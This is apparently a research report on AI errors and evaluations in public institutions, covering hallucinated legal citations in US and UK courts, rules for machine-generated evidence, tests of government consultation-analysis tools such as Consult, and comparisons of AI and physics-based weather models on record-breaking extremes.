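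The American figures are consistent with a plateau in new cases per quarter. Cases rose from 25 in early 2025 to 249 in the last quarter of that year, and the first quarter of 2026 was nearly the same, according to thenote.app's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* (2026). At 249 a quarter, 2026 would have almost twice as many cases as 2025 without any growth during the year. Later totals also fit a plateau. Langham (2026), writing for a bar association, counted 1,240 American cases in late July, and the total reached 1,492 by 10 October. That is a little over three new cases a day, about the same as in the first half of the year.

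These rates are rough, because new entries include old decisions that Charlotin found late, and the latest months look low at first because decisions take time to reach him. A plateau might also mean that judges no longer write about a familiar fault. Among lawyers, at least, cases show no sign of falling over the year as a whole, since Vaquill counted 207 American cases in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October.

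Penalties vary widely and depend partly on what the lawyer does after someone notices the error. The largest American penalty in Vaquill's count is about $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers in that case deleted fake cases but left the statements of law in place. A federal court in Oregon held that this corrected nothing and called it a cover-up. Deloitte's client in Australia accepted a similar correction.

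Government lawyers make these errors too. In October 2025, Stanford CIS (2025) found no prosecutors among the American cases on Charlotin's list. By October 2026, prosecutors were among about 20 entries that Vaquill could not class as lawyers or self-represented litigants. In England, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited an invented precedent in the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post. The newspaper understood that the invented precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search. A few months earlier, the CPS had apologised to the same court over two invented cases in extradition appeals, according to the Ukrainian news site GSMinfo's summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage.

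The British total is uncertain because the authorities publish no figures. Journalists at the *Guardian* searched for cases and found at least 25 in England and Wales in 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), listed 100 for the whole United Kingdom by late October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

### Judges who used AI

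In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued orders with similar errors. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and cited declarations by four people unconnected to the case, according to MeriTalk. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey attributed invented quotations to the defendants. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that both judges withdrew their decisions after litigants pointed out the errors.

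The judges at first blamed the withdrawals on clerical error, according to Above the Law's *Judges Admit The Obvious, Concede AI Used For Hallucinated Opinions*. They explained more fully only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them in October. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT without authorisation. Both said their chambers had issued the drafts before the usual review, according to Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

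Nobody applied the usual review to those drafts, so it is unknown whether it would have caught the errors. Both judges tightened it anyway. Particle News reports that Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI and added further levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review, and a final draft must come with a printed copy of every cited case. The printed copies should expose an invented case if they come from a court or a legal database and not, as in *Mata*, from the chatbot. They would not have exposed the four irrelevant declarations or the invented quotations, which somebody can find only by comparing the draft with the documents in the case.

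The Administrative Office of the US Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, issued interim guidance for federal judges on 31 July 2025. It allows the use of AI while the courts prepare permanent rules, according to FedScoop. New York's state courts issued an interim policy that October. The policy covers judges and other staff, and applies to court work on private devices as well as official ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025).

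AI training for judges lags behind the rules. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, a judge named Rodriguez calls the courts "woefully deficient" in vetting AI tools and teaching judges to use them. How many judges need the training is unclear. NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 judges from ten states, which show how some judges use AI but are too few to estimate how many do.

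### Evidence that a machine produced

Anyone with access to a law library can look up a cited case. A computer-generated figure is harder to challenge because it depends on data and code that usually only one side holds.

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party calling an expert witness to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party that submits a machine's output without an expert may avoid this test. For example, an insurer could offer an AI model's estimate of the hail that fell on a warehouse, with no meteorologist to answer questions.

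The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. If a human witness would have to satisfy Rule 702 to give the same conclusion, the machine's output would have to satisfy it too. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force and cannot take effect before December 2027, even if it passes every remaining stage.

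Such a rule would not cover AI text that a person presents as their own. GSMinfo describes an English case in which a man had threatened his former wife and her children with a knife. A police officer gave Microsoft Copilot a transcript of conversations with the mother and asked it for a forceful, emotional victim's statement that would move the judge. A court receives such a statement as the victim's own account, so nobody would think to check it as AI output.

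Until 2000, a party relying on computer records in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and the courts again presume, under common law, that a machine was in order unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The Post Office cases showed how much harm this can do. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI. When it showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the people who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, including some brought by other prosecutors. A defendant who blamed the software needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. The faults came fully to light only through a civil action by 555 claimants,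 in which the High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025, almost 25 years after the old safeguard ended.

The presumption fits AI models even less well than it fitted Horizon. Horizon's errors came from malfunctions, which engineers could log. A trained model can run exactly as its developers intended and still give a wrong answer, because its answers are estimates. Showing that the computer was working properly is therefore little evidence that the estimate is right. To judge that, a court needs the model's error rate on similar cases, which is roughly what Rule 702 would require a party to supply.

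### How far courts can rely on opponents

American and English courts leave most checking to the opposing party. This works well when that party has money, expertise and something to lose. The plaintiffs in *Hennepin* had all three, with lawyers from a private firm and several advocacy organisations. Checking by opponents works best for errors that are easy to confirm, such as an invented case or journal article.

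Some documents have no opposing party to challenge them. Plaintiffs in federal court must show a personal stake in the dispute, so an academic who finds an invented study in a policy that doesn't affect her can't sue. She can go to a newspaper, as Chris Rudge did with Deloitte's report.

When a case has an opposing side, that side bears the expense of checking the filings. Judge Linda Kevins of New York has complained that fake citations waste the other side's time and money as well as the court's, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). AI also makes it easy to produce long documents, which the other side has to read in full. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society of England and Wales, says that a lawyer using their own judgement would write three pages where a commercial AI tool produces 60 barely coherent ones (GSMinfo). A court can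 order the offender to pay some of these costs, but only after someone has found the error.

People without lawyers are in the weakest position. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), finds it unsurprising that they depend on free or cheap AI tools in a country where most people cannot afford a lawyer. These tools may serve them worse than they serve lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who describe their problem in everyday terms, or start from a mistaken idea of the law, probably get more invented law because the model may build on their mistake. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. People who can't recognise a fake case in their own filing are also unlikely to recognise one in their opponent's.

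Differences in who gets caught may distort Charlotin's figures, which include 885 self-represented litigants and 587 cases involving lawyers. A self-represented person who cites a fake case often faces a lawyer who will look it up in a legal database. When a lawyer cites one against a self-represented person, nobody looks it up unless the judge or a clerk does. This could explain some of the gap, though nobody can tell how much.

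AI checking tools could help even this out, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether five models could find errors planted in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, when allowed to run its own searches, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a user would have to look up roughly three false alarms for every two real errors. Newer models may do better. Limited access to sources held back even the best systems. *Mata* began with the same problem, and litigants who cannot pay for commercial legal databases also face it.

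Courts could instead make filers attach a copy of every case they cite, as Wingate now requires of his own staff. This would help an opponent who has no subscription to a legal database, although one without a lawyer may still need the judge to read the case. Attaching the output is not enough for machine-made evidence. The people the Post Office prosecuted could see the shortfall Horizon reported, but they also needed the fault records and money to pay someone who could interpret them.

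## Evaluations of AI in policy work: summaries, consultations and draft rules

Newspapers and courts find errors in documents after their release. A few government bodies have instead tested AI tools on defined tasks and compared the output with people's work. The teams that built the tools ran most of these tests, and the results depend heavily on how the comparison is designed.

### Summarising submissions

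The best-known government test of AI summaries is now out of date. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, hired Amazon Web Services to run it between 15 January and 16 February 2024, according to an ASIC account quoted by interest.co.nz. Meta's Llama2-70B model and ASIC staff followed the same instructions to summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, picking out and explaining references to ASIC. Riotact (2024) reports that reviewers found wrong information, missing nuance, misplaced context and overlooked emphasis in some of the summaries, which turned out to be the AI's.

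The AI summaries scored lower on every criterion. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* quotes the finding that they could create extra work, because staff have to check the facts and the original document sometimes presents the information better. ASIC staff told a Senate inquiry that the agency had shelved the tool after the pilot (FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*). The results became public only because a senator asked for them.

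The ASIC trial used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and ASIC expected later models to do better, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. The trial is therefore poor evidence about current models, but its list of faults is still useful. A reviewer can find wrong information by checking each line of a summary against the source, but has to know the source well to notice missing nuance or emphasis.

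### How Consult sorts consultation responses

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors usually read a sample, agree on a list of themes, then read all the responses and record which themes each one mentions. The Incubator for AI, a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult to do most of this.

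DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool from May 2025, describes how the tool uses GPT-4o to analyse consultation responses. The model first classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then extracts themes from batches of responses, merges duplicates and rewrites the themes in neutral language, so that "too expensive" might become "cost". Officials can edit the list of themes. Finally, the model goes through the responses again, marks which themes each one mentions and gives a reason for each choice.

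### How the evaluators measured agreement

The Incubator compares Consult's choices with a reviewer's by means of the F1 score. Suppose a reviewer finds two themes in a response, cost and safety, and Consult finds only cost. Consult's precision is 1, because the reviewer accepts everything it marked. Its recall is 0.5, because it found half of the reviewer's themes. The F1 score combines the two:

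F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The evaluators calculate this for each response and take the average.

The first test of Consult on a live consultation, by Makinson, Lowe and colleagues in *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The largest test, in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 reviewers assessed 87,738 responses to individual questions. Consult's F1 score was 0.816 against one reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concluded that Consult sorts responses at least as well as people do.

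The comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers saw its answer first and changed only what they disagreed with. A reviewer who clicked through without thinking would count as agreeing. Even careful reviewers could agree with Consult more than with each other. If two reviewers each change a different fifth of Consult's answers, each agrees with Consult on 80% of responses, but they agree with each other on only 60%, whether their changes were corrections or mistakes.

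The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and officials gave further feedback on the themes between them. Such changes can affect scores considerably. For responses collected by a campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against reviewers in the first phase, when the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator for AI calls this encouraging but does not explain the increase.

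The Department for Transport ran a more informative test of a similar tool, which it built with the Alan Turing Institute using Google's Gemini models. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a blind test, in which people sorted consultation responses without seeing the tool's answers, and live pilots, in which researchers corrected the tool's output. The F1 score was 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 in the pilots.

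| Test | Responses compared | Tool against people | People against each other | Did people see the tool's answer first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 consultation responses | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier test) | Yes |
| Consult, disability benefits | 70,738 | 0.816 | 0.710 (a separate 17,000) | Yes |
| DfT tool, blind test | 9,098 | 0.75 | No overall F1 score | No |
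| DfT tool, live pilots | 720 | 0.93 | No overall F1 score | Yes |

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, probably explains part of the gap between DfT's two scores. Other differences may also have contributed. The two tests used different questions, crowdworkers did some of the blind coding, and the developers had upgraded the models for most of the live questions. Still, a department that only asks staff to correct the tool's output can't tell how much of their agreement with it comes from anchoring.

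DSIT also reports a small test from November 2024 in which people sorted responses themselves. A senior policy adviser decided on the right themes for each response. Two less senior advisers matched those decisions 70 to 73% of the time and the AI did so 62% of the time, but the two advisers also agreed with each other only 62% of the time. People made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in almost 2.5% of cases, and the AI made none.

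Ministers and the public usually see a simpler version of these results. A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, described a test on evidence sent to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts almost 83% of the time, and the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But Consult had two chances to match, while each group had only one. A fairer figure, from the Incubator for AI's *Insights* page, is that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64 to 69% of responses. That is still above 55%, though the reviewers again started from Consult's suggestions.

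### What agreement cannot show

The F1 score measures how well a tool applies a list of themes, but the list may be incomplete. In the Scottish test, reviewers marked responses as "Other" 793 times and Consult did so 47 times. Reviewers sometimes used the label by mistake or to record a negative tone, but they also used it for important points that were missing from the list. Consult had included most of these points in its longer first list but dropped them when it merged themes. In the disability benefits consultation, officials chose themes from the long list, and only 4.5% of responses had no suitable theme, according to reviewers.

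DfT compared its tool's lists of themes with lists made by people. Without human help, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes on the human lists (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% on individual questions. Half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human lists. People may have missed some of these and the tool may have invented others, but the test can't show which. Another language model judged which themes matched, and it made errors too.

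The tool can't count responses under a theme that is missing from the list, so errors in the first step carry over to the second. The Department for Transport (DfT) cites an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, in which a language model did both steps and achieved a best F1 score of 0.45 compared with a fully human analysis. This is why DfT has officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list before the tool sorts anything.

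Counts can also mislead when the score is good. On one Scottish question, Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 responses to theme B's 277, while the reviewers ranked B first, with 329 to 250. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer from Consult than from the reviewers. Makinson and colleagues describe the effect of such differences on the rankings as negligible, and most themes moved by one place or less on average.

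Even a perfect count would not measure public opinion, because respondents choose to take part. DfT therefore advises its staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage. A count also doesn't show which arguments are good. If 3,000 people object to the cost of a licensing scheme and one lawyer points out that the draft law accidentally exempts most clinics, the lawyer's response matters more. DfT's tool has a separate search for such rare points. In the live pilots, it found 90% of the rare points on the final list, but that list can't include points that both the tool and the officials' sample missed.

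English courts expect public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously. In its record, DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that responses are "appropriately read and considered", and describes working with lawyers to resolve them. The Water Commission dealt with part of the problem by also having staff review the responses from stakeholders in detail.

### Time saved and time spent checking

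The Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses for the Water Commission in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If that means 22 hours of staff time, they can't have checked everything. Reviewers in the disability benefits test took a median of 19 seconds per response, and at that speed they could check about 4,200 responses in 22 hours. A sample of that size is enough to estimate an error rate, but not to find a particular response that the tool misread.

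Officials promise different amounts of human review. DSIT wrote in 2025 that civil servants would review and critique Consult's analysis. The Scottish reviewers wanted to check only a share of responses in future, but said they needed more confidence in the tool first. DfT already treats a formal check of the sorting as optional and concentrates on the list of themes. Officials took an average of 160 minutes on that work for every 100 responses they read. DfT's approach is sensible on its own figures, because the blind test found the tool better at applying a list of themes than at making one.

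The Department for Transport (DfT) estimates that its tool saves 50 to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation. It also claims to have saved about 15,000 hours so far, compared with having people rigorously analyse every response. DfT notes that departments don't always do this for very large consultations. Where officials would have read only a sample, some of those hours would never have been spent, and the real benefit is that the tool covers every response.

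Consistency is another benefit, because fatigue doesn't affect a tool. Neither department found that the tool it evaluated worked less well for some groups. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who did not. DfT found no systematic differences by age, education or language, although it recruited participants online and had too few people over 70 or without qualifications to test those groups.

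The clearest recent evidence on how much work checking takes comes from local planning. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool developed PlanAI, which summarises comments on planning documents. It handled three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand, according to the housing ministry (MHCLG) in *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). The ministry then paid for trials with five more authorities.

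MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90% in those trials, but only for one part of the process. Some authorities needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format the data and rerun the tool until the results were usable. For consultations as small as the first three, that would take longer than doing the work by hand. Greenwich found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policies, and some early reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. MHCLG gives no accuracy score. About 5% of respondents to Greater Cambridge's latest consultation opted out of AI summaries, so officers read those responses in the traditional way.

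Two other evaluations by the Incubator for AI found similar limits. In one, its software sped up identifying the main themes in 800 responses on digital inclusion, but staff still had to read every response to write the full report. In the other, in May 2026, the Incubator evaluated Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records. The Incubator estimated that Extract could halve the total time spent on this work, but judged it unsuitable without a person to correct the output.

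The government plans to offer Consult to all departments in 2027, according to its sign-up page, *Consult* (2026). The newest Consult evaluation the Incubator listed in mid-2026 dates from September 2025. DfT had to rewrite and retest its instructions each time it changed models, so the 2025 scores may not apply to whichever model Consult uses in 2027, and could be too low as easily as too high.

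### Draft rules and drug reviews

Officials who use Consult still do the writing themselves, but in January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write regulations. According to meeting notes, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." Undark (2026), which republished the report, adds that he wanted a complete draft within 30 days of the initial idea and thought Gemini's part should take no more than 20 minutes. According to Ascher's (2026) critical commentary, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, officials believed that AI could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing a rule.

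Staff recalled a presenter at a demonstration in December saying that most of the preambles to these rules was "word salad" that Gemini could produce. But the preamble is where an agency explains why it chose the rule and answers objections from the public, and a court judges the rule by those reasons, as in the teenage pregnancy case. If Gemini writes a plausible explanation that nobody at the department worked out, its lawyers will have to defend reasons that played no part in the department's decision.

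Under Zerzan's 30-day timeline, a draft would be ready by the end for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major rules. Its staff can judge whether an explanation is convincing, but they can't easily tell whether anyone at the department tested it. No published evaluation appears to compare Gemini's draft rules with those written by department staff, so the public can't tell what "good enough" means in practice.

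In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff Elsa, an assistant that runs on a language model. The agency said Elsa would help them summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. In July, current and former officials told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, replied that he had not heard those concerns and that staff did not have to use it. Reviewers who distrust Elsa can therefore avoid it, but this does not protect those who trust it too much. If a summary of 200 side-effect reports left out the three that describe liver failure, a reviewer who trusted the summary would find out only by reading the reports.

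### From source papers to the minister

A claim can change before it reaches the decision-maker, even if every source is real. Suppose a minister asks whether to fund free school breakfasts, and officials use a language model at each stage of the briefing. In one trial of 30 primary schools in a single city, attendance rose by 2 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0 to 4, and test scores did not change. Two other trials found no effect on attendance.

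| Stage | What the text contains | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The first trial only | Selection: the two trials that found no effect are missing |
| Summary | "Attendance rose by 2 points (range 0 to 4) in 30 schools in one city" | Omission: the result for test scores has gone |
| Draft briefing | "Free breakfasts raise attendance by 2 points (range 0 to 4)" | Overgeneralisation: a result from one city has become a general rule |
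| Note to the minister | "Free breakfasts will raise attendance by 2 points" | Lost uncertainty: the range, which included no effect, has gone |

The footnote is correct throughout, so a clerk who checks it will find a real trial with the right figure. People also make these changes, especially when they have to condense forty pages into one.

The evaluations above mostly measure single steps, and good scores on each step don't guarantee a good final result. If each of the four stages preserved a claim 95% of the time, and errors at different stages were unrelated, about 81% of claims would reach the minister intact.

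An official who compares the note with the previous draft will find only the last change, because each version looks like a fair summary of the one before. Comparing the note with the trial itself would reveal the omission, the overgeneralisation and the lost uncertainty. The two missing trials are harder to find because they are not in the file, so somebody has to repeat the search by another method.

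## Forecast verification: AI weather models in public services

Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days against measurements of temperature, wind and rain, whereas an official who reads a briefing on free school breakfasts may never learn whether its claim was right. Forecasters also have far more evidence than the teams that test policy tools. The largest evaluation of Consult, the British consultation tool, covered 87,738 responses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) scored each model on about 20 million pairs of forecast and outcome for every weather variable and forecast length. Those pairs are not fully independent, since one heatwave covers many neighbouring places for several days, but together they cover a year of the world's weather.

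Outsiders can also run these tests without the developer's help, because a public archive, WeatherBench 2, holds past forecasts from AI and physics-based models along with data on the weather that followed. The archive doesn't cover every model, and Physics World reports that large technology companies are developing some of the newest ones and have not made them publicly available.

Despite this evidence, researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about which kind of model better predicts record-breaking weather, when public warnings matter most. They disagreed mainly about how to score the forecasts.

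### What the weather services run

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs AI models alongside its physics-based system, the IFS. The AI model AIFS produces a single forecast, and ECMWF added an ensemble version in July 2025. The IFS likewise has a single high-resolution run, called HRES, and an ensemble of about 50 runs that start from slightly different conditions.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put an AI model called AIGFS into operation in December 2025 and kept its physics-based counterpart, the GFS, running. An AIGFS forecast takes 0.3% of the computing that a GFS forecast needs. NOAA also runs an AI ensemble and a hybrid ensemble that combines members from the AI and physics-based ensembles. In 2025, Britain's Met Office was still developing its own AI model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute, and based its forecasts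 on the physics-based Unified Model.

The 0.3% covers running the model but excludes training it and working out the state of the atmosphere from which each forecast starts. Still, because each forecast takes so little computing, a service can run a larger ensemble, or run one more often.

The public rarely sees a model's raw output. Services first correct it statistically for known errors, often blend several models, and let forecasters adjust the result. This matters for the dispute because a raw physics-based forecast can look worse than the one a service would issue.

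### How to score a probability

Suppose that everything known on Monday gives a 20% chance that Thursday's temperature will break the local record. Here are three possible forecasts:

- An AI model trained to minimise its squared error predicts the average of the possible temperatures. That average lies below the record, so this forecast never predicts a record.
- A single run of a perfect physics-based model follows one possible future. It breaks the record in a fifth of such cases, but the atmosphere is chaotic, so these are no more likely than the others to be the cases in which the real temperature breaks it.
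- An ensemble gives a probability of 20%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Forecasters average it over many cases, and lower is better. In the example, the averages are:

- Mean: 0.2 × (0 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0)² = 0.20
- Single run: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, the chance that the run and the weather disagree
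- Stated 20%: 0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

Over 100 such days, with 20 records, the result looks like this:

| Forecast | Records predicted | False alarms | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the possible temperatures | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One random run | 4 of 20 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Stated probability of 20% | No yes-or-no prediction | None | 0.16 |

Counting only the records predicted would favor the random run, which has the worst Brier score. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. A test restricted to days when an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would get a perfect score.

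The Brier score penalises a miss as heavily as a false alarm, but one may cost a city more than the other. Suppose opening cooling centres costs £10,000 a day and prevents £100,000 of harm if the record is broken. Over the 100 days, a city that followed the mean would never open them and would suffer £2 million of harm. Following the random run would cost £1.8 million, for 20 openings and 16 missed records. A city that knew the chance was 20% would open the centres every day, for £1 million. If the preventable harm were only £30,000, the mean would cost £600,000 and the random run £680,000. A city that knew the probability would then keep the centres closed and also lose £600,000. The better of the two single forecasts therefore depends on the user, but the probability is at least as good as either in both cases.

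The Brier score covers one threshold, such as the old record. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, y is the observed temperature, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, the CRPS equals the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random with replacement. If an ensemble has two members, 36 and 40 degrees, and the observed temperature is 40, the average distance to the observation is 2 and the average distance between two random draws is also 2, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A single forecast of 38 degrees would score 2, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error.

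To focus on extremes, researchers add up a forecast's scores only at thresholds above the old record. They still include days when no record was set, so false alarms count against the forecast.

### Single forecasts of record weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES. Each of the four models produces a single forecast. The team defined a record as a value beyond anything in the ERA5 reanalysis for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, counting each grid point and time separately.

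Over all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at nearly every forecast length, and its lead was largest in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild. The models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the highest value in the training data loosely capped their forecasts. Results for 2018 were similar.

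In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Sebastian Engelke, one of the authors, explained the result by saying that AI models are "relatively constrained" to the range of their training data. The equations in a physics-based model are not limited to that range.

The worked example suggests another explanation. The three AI models are trained to predict an average or middle value, while HRES predicts one possible outcome. HRES would therefore do better on days chosen because a record occurred, even if the AI models had used the available information equally well.

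Zhang and colleagues ran further tests to address the forecaster's dilemma. They compared precision (lowered by false alarms) with recall (lowered by misses), raising or lowering all of a model's forecasts by varying amounts to see how it traded one against the other. HRES did better for all three types of record. It was also more accurate when they looked only at cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record. These checks make it hard to dismiss the whole result as an effect of counting hits.

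### AI ensembles and record heat

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles instead, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, a preprint from October. They tested Google's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 against the IFS ensemble and a statistically corrected version of it, using forecasts of land temperatures in 2022 up to five days ahead. For each place, the correction shifts the ensemble's average and adjusts its spread, based on the errors in forecasts for 2018 and 2019.

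| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Records observed for every 100 forecast, three days ahead | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, uncorrected | 39–45% | 148 | Baseline |
| IFS, corrected | 9–16% | 72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | About 95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 | 24% |

The uncorrected IFS ensemble was too narrow, so forecasters relying on it would have had no warning of about two in five records. In the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

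The correction removed most of these misses, so a service that corrects its forecasts would have missed far fewer than two in five records. Much of the gap in misses between the IFS and the AI ensembles therefore comes from errors that a simple statistical method can repair. But the corrected ensemble also overpredicted records, which lowers the number of misses. Only 72 records occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied. The Brier score penalises both misses and overprediction, and on that score GenCast still beats the corrected IFS by about 8% and WeatherNext 2 by about 12%. That lead is more relevant to a weather service than the gap between miss rates of 9–17% and 39–45%. It could shrink or grow, because services use more elaborate corrections and could also apply them to AI models.

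The result also depends on which data represent the actual weather. There is no thermometer at every grid point, so researchers usually compare forecasts with an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's state that combines observations with a short physics-based forecast. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis and repeated the test with ERA5. In 2022, 795,818 records were set according to the operational analysis and 622,799 according to ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

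When scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles were no longer consistently better, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Developers had adjusted both AI models to the operational analysis, which shows more detail in mountains than ERA5 does. If the models correctly predicted a record that appeared only in the operational analysis, the forecast counted as a false alarm against ERA5 instead of a hit.

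The team then used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are a better check but not a fully independent one, since both analyses draw on them. WeatherNext 2 beat the uncorrected IFS ensemble by 10% on the Brier score for records at three days and by 19% twelve hours later. But 50–52% of the station records lay above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. These misses are partly due to scale, since a grid cell covers hundreds of square kilometres and a station measures one spot. However, people also experience heat in one spot, so the station figures are the more sobering guide to what a warning based on uncorrected ensembles would miss.

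The results support using AI ensembles to forecast heat, but they cover only one year and one variable, and they use the IFS as it was in 2022, before ECMWF increased the ensemble's resolution. GenCast's advantage in forecasting records also nearly disappeared in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

### How the choice of score changes the ranking

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied several scores to the same set of forecasts. It compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora on heat, cold and wind records in 2022. Zhongwei Zhang, a co-author, also led the study that favoured physics-based models.

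When they scored only the cases in which a record occurred, HRES was generally best, as in Zhang's earlier study. When they used a squared error that concentrates on values beyond the old record but includes false alarms, HRES was worst at longer forecast lengths. The miss and false alarm rates they report explain why. For every 100 records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, the rates imply:

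| Model | Heat: predicted / false alarms | Cold: predicted / false alarms | Wind: predicted / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
| Aurora | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |

HRES predicted about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. A hospital that can cheaply call in extra staff might prefer HRES, while a city that would have to close its schools might prefer Aurora.

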